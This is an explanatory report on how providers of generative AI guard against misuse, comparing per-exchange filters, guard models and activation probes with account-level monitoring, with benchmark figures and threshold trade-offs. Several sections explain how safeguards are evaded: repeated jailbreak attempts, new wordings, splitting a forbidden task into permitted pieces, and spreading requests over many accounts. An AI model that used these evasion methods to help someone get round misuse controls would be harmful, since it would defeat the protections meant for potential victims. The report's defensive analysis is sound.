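# Static guardrails and behaviour-based monitoring for deployed generative AI systems

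## What is the difference between a static guardrail and behaviour-based monitoring?

Companies that run generative AI services forbid some uses, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and enforce these rules with two kinds of technical defence. A static guardrail is a filter that checks each prompt and its answer in isolation, using a rule or classifier that stays fixed between updates. Behaviour-based monitoring detects misuse from patterns across many exchanges, accounts or days. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Clifford distinguishes them by purpose. Filters are meant to prevent misuse, while monitoring lets a developer respond to a first case of misuse, or a first attempt, by limiting what the same user can do next. For example, if an input filter repeatedly blocks a user's requests, the user might get a warning, temporarily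 lose some access or be banned.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a model to write a short notice telling a bank's customers that their accounts are on hold and that they must confirm their details through a link. Both banks and fraudsters send notices like this.

The prompt arrives with something that identifies its source, usually an account or an API key (the credential a company's software uses to call the model directly). The service runs an input filter before the model writes anything. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others on its Azure cloud, uses neural classifiers that detect four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity. The bank notice falls in none of these categories, but a classifier built for fraud might catch it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of specialised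 classifiers, each a version of the company's own model, Claude, that looks for one type of violation. When one of them detects likely spam or malware, the service can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, the service can stop the answer altogether.

The request then reaches the model, which may refuse it because of its training. The model keeps no record of the request. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that no prompts or answers are stored in them. A chat seems to have memory because the service around the model fetches earlier messages from a store and adds them to the new prompt. A filter that reads the whole prompt can therefore check earlier turns of the same conversation, but not a conversation the same person had yesterday.

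An output filter then checks the answer in the same way before the service delivers it. Both filters run while the user waits, which limits how much computation they can use.

The static guardrail's part ends here, and the service logs the exchange. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold the prompt, the response and the classifiers' outputs, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Behaviour-based monitoring uses records like these. Microsoft scores each customer's pattern of use by how often its classifiers have found harmful content, how severe that content was, and whether the conduct looks intentional. Repeated attempts at a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent) raise the score. A second model may then review a sample of the flagged exchanges, and an authorised employee may step in if the automated review's confidence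 is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain, though severe or recurring abuse can lead to suspension. OpenAI's human reviewers also consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time.

A reviewer can learn very little from one bank notice, but a good deal more from seeing that an account that used to ask for recipes requested four hundred in an afternoon, each naming a different bank. That pattern is visible only in the log. A monitor that only counts filter hits would miss it, because no filter fired. The monitor would need to track the volume of requests or the output shape, meaning the form, length, type and repetition of what the system produces, apart from its topic. Anthropic compares signs such as sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical usage. For some risks, it also summarises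 individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, looking for conduct that appears to break the rules only in aggregate.

Real paths are often more complicated than this. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the workflow of an application that uses outside tools into eight stages. Several of these can loop, so one instruction from a user may set off a long series of calls to the model. When a business builds a product on a provider's model, the provider may not know which of the business's users sent each prompt. To detect abusive individuals, Microsoft relies on its customers to send user information with each call.

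### Two meanings of "static"

People who call a filter static may mean that it never learns or that it has no access to what happened before. A detector can have either defect without the other.

| | Detector stays fixed | Detector changes with new data |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one exchange (stateless) | Keyword list; frozen classifier | Classifier retrained every week |
| Judges a history (stateful) | Fixed limit on requests per account | Account monitor that adapts to each account's usage |

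People tend to forget limits on requests. A rule of "no more than 20 requests an hour" involves no learning, but it needs a count of earlier requests. It would block most of the four hundred bank notices, but it would also block a law firm on a busy day because it does not depend on content.

More capable designs belong in the same cell. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests one defence that gives a classifier the last *k* queries in a user's history, with *k* below 100 because the classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once. A second defence keeps the user's prompts that have scored as most harmful so far. Once the classifier classifies that collection as misuse, the service refuses the user's later requests. Neither design requires the classifier to change over time. The second also shows that monitoring can use past prompts to block the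 next one without waiting for an analyst to review the log.

A classifier retrained every week is a borderline case, but it still counts as a static guardrail because it does not change between updates. Retraining helps it recognise new wordings but gives it no information about the account. A stateless detector computes a function *f*(*x*) of the current exchange *x*, while a stateful one computes *f*(*x*, *h*), where *h* is the record of earlier exchanges. If a bank's press officer and a fraudster send the same prompt and get the same answer, *x* is identical, so *f*(*x*) must give both the same verdict, however good the training data. More frequent updates can keep the classifier current, but distinguishing these two users requires keeping records of their earlier exchanges.

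*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares a range of defences by what information each one keeps from earlier requests. A word-matching filter uses only the current request, as does Granite, a guard model (a language model trained or instructed to label prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed). Other defences keep a running summary of the history or a record of the capabilities that a user's requests add up to.

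This difference has recently become commercially important because many regulated firms prefer zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems compatible with this arrangement evaluate each interaction individually, and previews an automated system meant to find patterns across related interactions. Anthropic put its own version into public beta in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that it adds a layer that looks across requests to the older screening of single requests. Looking across requests still requires someone to store them. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that customers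 must keep 30 days of prompts and responses in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans.

### How to measure a detector

Every detector misses some misuse and flags some legitimate use. A hypothetical monitor examines 10,000 accounts, 100 of which are misusing the service.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
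| Legitimate use | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. The base rate is the share of misuse among everything the detector examines, here 1%. Precision is low because the base rate is low. There are so many legitimate accounts that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the 80 flagged correctly.

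Precision can be much lower in practice. Snowflake, a data-storage company, built a detector that reads the whole sequence of an AI agent's actions in a session and tested it on internal data. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports that reviewers checked 610 flagged sessions, confirmed 21 as dangerous and found 561 to be authorised work. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 unresolved sessions were also dangerous. Recall is unknown because the figures cover only flagged sessions.

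Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how many innocent people a deployed detector will flag. All these rates also need a unit, since flagging 2% of exchanges can affect a very different number of customers from flagging 2% of accounts.

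### The ancestry in computer security

Both approaches predate language models. *The Future of Misuse Detection*, a retrospective column in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, traces one line of work at the research institute SRI. It started in 1983 with statistical profiles of users, intended to expose insiders who abused their access. SRI then built a rule-based expert system into its Intrusion Detection Expert System, and a successor combined rules with profiles. EMERALD followed a few years later and spread detection and response across large networks.

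Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* gave behaviour-based monitoring its general form. The model builds a profile of each user's normal activity from audit records of who did what to which file or program and when, and it reports an anomaly when new activity departs from that profile. One of its statistical tests tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of some count, such as failed passwords per day, and flags any value outside μ ± *d*σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values fall outside that range, whatever the shape of the distribution, so with *d* = 4 the test flags at most 6.25% of them. This limit holds only while the user's habits stay the same.

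The rival approach stores descriptions of known attacks, called signatures, and looks for a match, as antivirus software does. Signature matching is precise about attacks that somebody has already described and blind to the rest. Anomaly detection can catch an attack nobody has described, at the price of flagging honest people who change their habits. *The Future of Misuse Detection* lists the troubles that persisted: too many false positives and false negatives, profiles that drift, and the chance for an insider to train the profile by misbehaving gradually. (Some security writers reserve "misuse detection" for signature matching alone; the column uses it, as is usual for AI services, for the detection of abuse by any method.)

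Guardrails correspond only loosely to signatures, and monitoring only loosely to anomaly detection. Microsoft's count of repeated jailbreak attempts is a signature that spans many exchanges, while Zhang and colleagues propose an anomaly test for a single prompt. Their test measures how far the prompt's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) lies from those of past harmless queries.

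The audit log, the profile, the threshold and the trade-off between the two kinds of error all carry over to AI services. Signatures carry over badly because a prompt can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways, while a computer command has a fixed grammar. Zhang and colleagues observe that faults in ordinary software tend to produce explicit symptoms, whereas threats to applications built on language models often depend on context and resist standard measures. Normal behaviour is also much harder to define. An accounts clerk in 1987 ran a handful of programs, so a departure from them was informative, but one chatbot account may cover recipes, a divorce and a Python script in a morning. Even within a single firm, most of what Snowflake's detector flagged was legitimate work whose mechanics resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Monitoring is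 easier in one respect, because users often state their purpose in plain words and a second model can read and summarise thousands of these statements, which no system built on login counts could do.

### The case for monitoring

The argument for behavioural monitoring is that an adversary can keep varying requests until one passes a fixed filter, but these attempts leave a trace in how the requests change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that serious misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient. Credential theft is the clearest example, because requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues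 go further and hold that the main obstacle to trustworthy deployment is the lack of such monitoring rather than any shortage of model capability. However, theirs is a position paper, and Anthropic was explaining a retention policy that its customers disliked, so neither source settles the matter. The argument holds only if misuse leaves patterns that honest use seldom produces and the provider can tell which requests belong together. The flags must also come early enough to prevent harm and be right often enough that acting on them does not drive away the service's intended users.

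## How do static guardrails work, and what do they stop?

A static guardrail must assess each exchange on its own, usually while the user waits. The simplest filters search for particular words, and the most elaborate use a second language model to apply a written policy. More accurate filters generally need more time and computation, so many services run a simple filter on everything and a more demanding one only on what the simple filter flags.

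### Word lists and pattern rules

A word list blocks any text that contains a listed term, while a pattern rule blocks any string with a certain shape, such as 16 digits in a row for a card number. Either can filter inputs or outputs. Matching text takes almost no computation and causes no noticeable delay, and an administrator can update the filter by editing a line. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared three cloud platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, and all three let customers add their own lists.

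These filters make predictable mistakes. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that every wrongful block in one test came from a harmless number in the same format as a sensitive one, such as a 16-digit order reference or a 14-digit invoice number that the filter mistook for a card number. Filtering by word causes the same problem. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which programmers use for ending a computer process. A rule against "confirm your account details" would block a bank's genuine notice as well as a fraudulent one, and it would miss a notice that made the same request in other words.

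### Trained text classifiers

To train a classifier, people usually collect thousands of texts and label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes. The classifier never receives the policy. It learns whatever the unsafe examples have in common and uses that to score new text, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

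Classifiers of this kind can be very small. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which detects only attempts to manipulate a model through its prompt, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training). The smaller version costs less to run but detects somewhat fewer attempts. A classifier can recognise wordings that aren't on any list if they resemble its training examples. However, it is slower to update than a list, because the provider has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier whenever its policy changes.

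### Guard models

A guard model writes its verdict as text. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* describes one with 12 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics processor. Given a prompt or an answer, it writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it adds codes for one or more of 14 hazard categories, which range from violent crime to false information about voting. On English answers in Meta's own test, it had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. In seven other languages, the averages were 43% and 3%, so it missed more harmful answers but wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones.

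An operator can use the same guard model to check prompts, answers or both. Checking the prompt catches a problem before the service generates an answer. If the operator checks the answer instead, the protected model may respond safely to a bad prompt, and then nothing needs to be blocked. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more than checking answers did, but it also increased refusals more.

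Most guard models need the complete answer before they can judge it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from Alibaba's model-building team, describes a version of Qwen3Guard that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the protected model produces it, so the service can stop an answer partway through. This version is slightly less accurate than the one that reads whole answers. Both come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

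Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some services would allow and others would not. To find such cases, Qwen trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model in each pair stricter than the other. It then gave this label to texts on which the two models disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode) without retraining the model.

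OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy each time it classifies a text, then gives a verdict and the reasoning behind it. A games forum, for instance, could write a policy about cheating and revise it the same day. OpenAI recommends this approach where harms change quickly or where there are too few examples to train a classifier.

The model needs extra time and computation because it writes out its reasoning before it decides. The smaller version, with 20 billion parameters, fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed, but running it on every message would still take a lot of computation. For its own services, OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner. Small classifiers select what it examines, and in some cases it runs in the background while the user already has the answer. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computation in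 some of the company's recent launches.

A model that reads the policy can still misjudge a text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test in which models applied several policies to each text at once. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right for 46.3% and 43.6% of the texts, and Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2%. This measure is strict because one wrong label fails the whole text. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would score only 48%. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

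Guard models that do not reason at length cause little delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds for its own compact model, 53.4 for a competing model with 2 billion parameters and 71.8 for one with 8 billion. These figures depend heavily on the set-up, and the compact model took more than twice as long under different server settings.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

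Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to combine the speed of a trained classifier with the flexibility of a written policy. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes prompts and answers that cover both lists. The team translates and paraphrases these texts, adds known styles of jailbreak, and trains its classifiers on the result together with a large pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, the team edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

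The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the whole prompt before the model answers. The other reads the answer as it appears and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate crosses a threshold, the service stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made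 it impractical to deploy.

The second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and less than 5% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures are much better for a commercial service than the first version's, but paid attackers had not tried to break the second version. The evidence of resistance to determined attackers therefore came from a different system than the evidence of a tolerable refusal rate.

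Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested both properties on the same systems. They had found that checking the prompt and answer separately left gaps, so they switched to an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together. This made the safeguard use 50% more compute. To reduce that, they put a smaller classifier in front, which sent only about 10% of exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, a probe that reads the protected model's internal state does the first check and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges.

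| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attack queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The gain in robustness is less certain because attackers found so few serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could partly be luck. No attack on the final version got answers to all eight target questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, although experts outside the bounty programme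 found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own measurement of the older design was 0.073%, so the improvement is modest. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a background trial. It includes any correct refusals, so wrongful ones affected at most one query in 2,000. All these figures concern a narrow group of weapons topics that few customers ask about. A fraud filter would have a harder task, because the forbidden text often looks like ordinary business correspondence.

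### Probes that read internal activations

While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and averages over all *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j* and *w* is the list of weights. If the score passes a threshold, the service can refuse the request or send it to a more thorough filter.

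A probe requires little extra computation because the model already computes the activations it reads. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Probes also add almost no delay. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a provider that replaces the model must train a new probe.

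*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was very long prompts. If 10 consecutive harmful tokens each score 5 and a prompt's other 990 tokens each score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. The remedy is to average over short stretches and keep the highest result, which here would be 5. The simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, while a probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of 10 tokens missed 3%. Relying on the highest score can cause false alarms, however, because a long harmless prompt offers many chances for something to score high by accident. One such design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

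Kramár and colleagues compared the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed** | | |
| Short attack prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
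| Attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor the language model is better on every test. Their weighted average errors across all the tests were comparable, at 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for the language model, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for most prompts and the language model for the 8% the probe was least certain about gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google has since used these findings to put probes into its public versions of Gemini. Error rates are still high for attacks over several turns and for new jailbreaks, and Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

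A probe may also add little to the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each threshold so that the monitor flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. At those thresholds, as the title indicates, the monitors do no better than the model's refusals. A probe could still be worth having if it caught harmful prompts that the model would have answered. Its threshold is also much easier to adjust than the model's training.

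### Several filters on the same prompts

Developers usually test their filters on different prompts, so their results are hard to compare. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on the same 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of which were unsafe. It scored each model by F1, a combination of precision and recall that reaches 100% only when both are perfect. PolyGuard-8B came first with 91.2%. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.4%, and the smallest, with only 0.6 billion parameters, still scored 85.5%. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model scored 87.0% and Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5%. Most of the models did worse when they had to judge the written reasoning that some AI systems produce before an answer.

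An F1 score does not show how a model's errors divide between missed unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged safe ones. A model that missed 10% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones would score about 91% on this test, and so would one that missed 4% and wrongly flagged 20%. If only 1% of prompts were unsafe, even the first model would produce eleven wrong flags for every correct one.

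Unit 42 counted both kinds of error for the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. It set every filter to its strictest level and used the same underlying model throughout.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, most of them mathematics questions. All three platforms wrongly blocked some requests to review computer code. The output filters caught at most two jailbreaks, partly because the model had often already refused. Unit 42 finished these tests before 10 March 2025, and its parent company sells protection for AI systems, so the platforms' ranking is less informative than how widely their results varied. Even at the strictest settings,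 platforms selling the same kind of safeguard differed more than a hundredfold in how many harmless prompts they blocked.

False positive rates depend just as much on the test prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The model refused 8% of them with no filter. Adding either of two filters that check only surface features of the text did not change that rate, while a guard model and a probe each raised it to 26%. Most customers rarely write such prompts, which helps explain why Anthropic's system refuses only 0.05% of real traffic, but chemistry teachers and security engineers write them often. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers added more refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

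### Moving the threshold

As operators lower a filter's threshold, it blocks more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose a filter scores 100,000 prompts from 0 to 1, and 100 of them are harmful.

| Block scores above | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 (0.05%) |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 400 (0.4%) |
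| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 1,998 (2%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 25 more harmful prompts but blocks 350 more harmless ones, or 14 for each harmful prompt stopped. Lowering it again to 0.5 stops only 10 more harmful prompts and blocks about 1,600 more harmless ones, or 160 for each. The ratio worsens because the filter has already caught the obvious cases, and the remaining harmful prompts have scores like those of many harmless ones.

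Which threshold is best depends on how bad each error is. Kramár and colleagues put numbers on this. They gave false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5 and false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2, reasoning that real attacks are very rare. With the first two weights, the weighted error in the example at a threshold of 0.7 is

(5 × 15% + 50 × 0.4%) / 55 ≈ 1.7%

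compared with 2.3% at 0.5 and 3.7% at 0.9, so 0.7 is best. If both errors counted equally, 0.5 would be best. The filter is the same in both cases, and only the judgement about harm has changed. A provider worried about nuclear weapons might reasonably accept many more wrongful refusals than one worried about rude poems.

Another method is to cap false positives and catch as much as possible within that cap. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within set limits. One limit was that the false positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations.

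Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 91.4% on the Aegis test set but only 68.9% on ToxicChat. Loose mode reverses the order, with 76.0% on Aegis and 82.8% on ToxicChat. Qwen attributes this to ToxicChat's labellers being more permissive than Aegis's. An operator who picks a filter by its published score may therefore get one that applies a different definition of harm from their own.

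Better training can reduce both false positives and missed attacks, which changing the threshold cannot do. Sharma and colleagues' prototype had refused 44% of traffic. When they applied their improved training method to the same weapons rules, the false positive rate was about 1.7%, and a smaller share of the attacks sampled from the bounty programme succeeded.

### Where filters are strong

A filter's main advantage is that it acts before the harm. Banning a user later does little to help when information is dangerous the first time someone reads it. But a filter also depends on the software around it. In the test of the 2025 prototype, an implementation mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this mistake.

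A filter also needs no user history, so it works on the first request from a new account and under zero data retention. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can use a downloaded guard model without sending records to anyone.

A stateless filter ignores who sent a prompt, so nobody faces closer scrutiny because of an earlier conversation or an unusual pattern of work. It treats people who send identical text equally, but people who write in different languages or about different subjects can get different results. Llama Guard 4 misses more harmful content in the other languages Meta tested than in English, and a chemist will be refused more often than a novelist.

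Finally, a developer can test a fixed filter before release by running it on stored attacks and ordinary prompts, and repeat the same test after every update. They can also invite people to attack the filter, as Cunningham and colleagues did with each of their four designs. However, the results apply only to the kinds of attack tested, and adversaries can change their methods after release. Testing a monitor in advance is harder because it requires realistic records of what whole accounts do over days or weeks.

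## Why do fixed filters fall behind adversaries?

Critics give four reasons to expect a filter to do worse after release than it did in testing. Adversaries can retry until something passes, new wordings appear after training, some requests are harmful only in combination, and several theorems are said to show that no filter is complete. The usual reply is that developers can update their filters, so each argument needs to be tested against both a filter that never changes and one that changes every week.

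### Retrying against a fixed target

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the prompts an adversary might try would pass a filter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 1 in 1,000, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000.

Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a prompt gains nothing if the filter always gives the same verdict, and close variants tend to fail together. But the adversary learns from each refusal which wordings to abandon, so later attempts can be better than random ones. The filter is stateless, so it does not use earlier attempts to judge later ones.

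The record of past defences gives this argument some support. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, point out that people publicly broke even strong defences for language models within hours of their release. They compare this to computer vision, where a decade of work on classifiers that resist manipulation has made little progress.

But *p* can be very small. Attackers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 queries against the last weapons filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Sending that many queries at one a minute, day and night, would take four and a half months. A fraud filter has to be more lenient, so retrying is a much greater threat to it.

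The obvious remedy is to count each account's refusals, which is already a simple form of monitoring. If the service suspends an account after 20 refusals, an adversary facing the 1-in-1,000 filter has a 2% chance of success instead of 63%. But the adversary can easily regain the full 1,000 attempts by using 50 accounts, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

### New wordings after training

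A filter can also fall behind attackers who never test it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't tailor their prompts to it. Its figures therefore show how a detector's performance changes over time when attackers don't retry prompts against it.

Providers rarely share their traffic, so Piet and colleagues built a timeline from public sources. Archived copies of one source, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks, yielded 76 distinct jailbreaks and their daily vote counts from February to December 2023. For each day, the team drew ten jailbreaks at random, weighting half the draws by total votes, to imitate novices who use the best-known jailbreaks, and half by the rise in votes, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. This produced 3,000 prompts, and most of the other 900 came from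 online forums. The team added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one. It also included 19,650 harmless prompts sent to a public chatbot over the same months.

In one study, a detector trained on the first of ten months of data and run unchanged on the other nine went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5%. Retraining it every week removed nearly all of that increase.

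| Detector | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The last row is surprising because nobody labelled data after the first month. Each week the detector classified the new prompts, and the team trained the next version on those labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to label most of the new ones correctly. It worked less well when the team started with one week of human labels instead of a month. Recall was 97.3% at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for weekly human labelling.

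These results confirm that fixed filters decay, but the decay was slow. Even in the last month, the unchanged detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate. The data probably also overstate the benefit of retraining, since most of the prompts come from the same 76 jailbreaks with different requests attached. A detector retrained in June would be tested on many of the same jailbreak texts in July.

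Retraining helped far less against new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A separate method, which the team calls "active monitoring", caught 51% and 79%. It takes prompts that have already produced a harmful answer, replaces the original request with ten known harmful ones, and checks how many kinds of harm each prompt unlocks. It examines each prompt and its effects separately, rather than patterns of use across exchanges.

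Filters can degrade even without an adversary. Some classifiers use embeddings from another model as input, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that small updates to that model can break them without any visible sign. The paper recommends retraining the classifier after every update and warns against relying on the classifier's confidence scores to detect failures.

Legitimate use can also differ from what the developer expected. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model. An operator who raised the threshold to reduce these false alarms would miss more attacks.

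### Harm that exists only in a combination

Retries and new wordings exploit a filter's mistakes, and a better filter would make fewer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a problem that remains even if the filter makes no mistakes. If someone can assemble a forbidden text from pieces that are each permitted, they can request the pieces separately, and a filter that judges every piece correctly will let them all through.

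Retraining does not help, because the filter has made no error to correct. The provider could move one of the pieces out of *P*, but the filter would then refuse everyone who wants that piece for an honest purpose. If one in 10,000 people who request it means harm, the filter refuses 9,999 legitimate requests to stop one harmful one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem, and recommend access controls and user monitoring.

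The argument applies only to adversaries who know how to divide the task and put the pieces back together, which excludes many novices. Some harmful tasks also have an essential piece that almost no honest user needs, and a filter can block requests for that piece. Monitoring that keeps a record of earlier requests can fail too, because the adversary can spread the pieces over several accounts or companies. Experiments are needed to measure how often such a record reveals split-request misuse.

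### Proofs that no filter is complete

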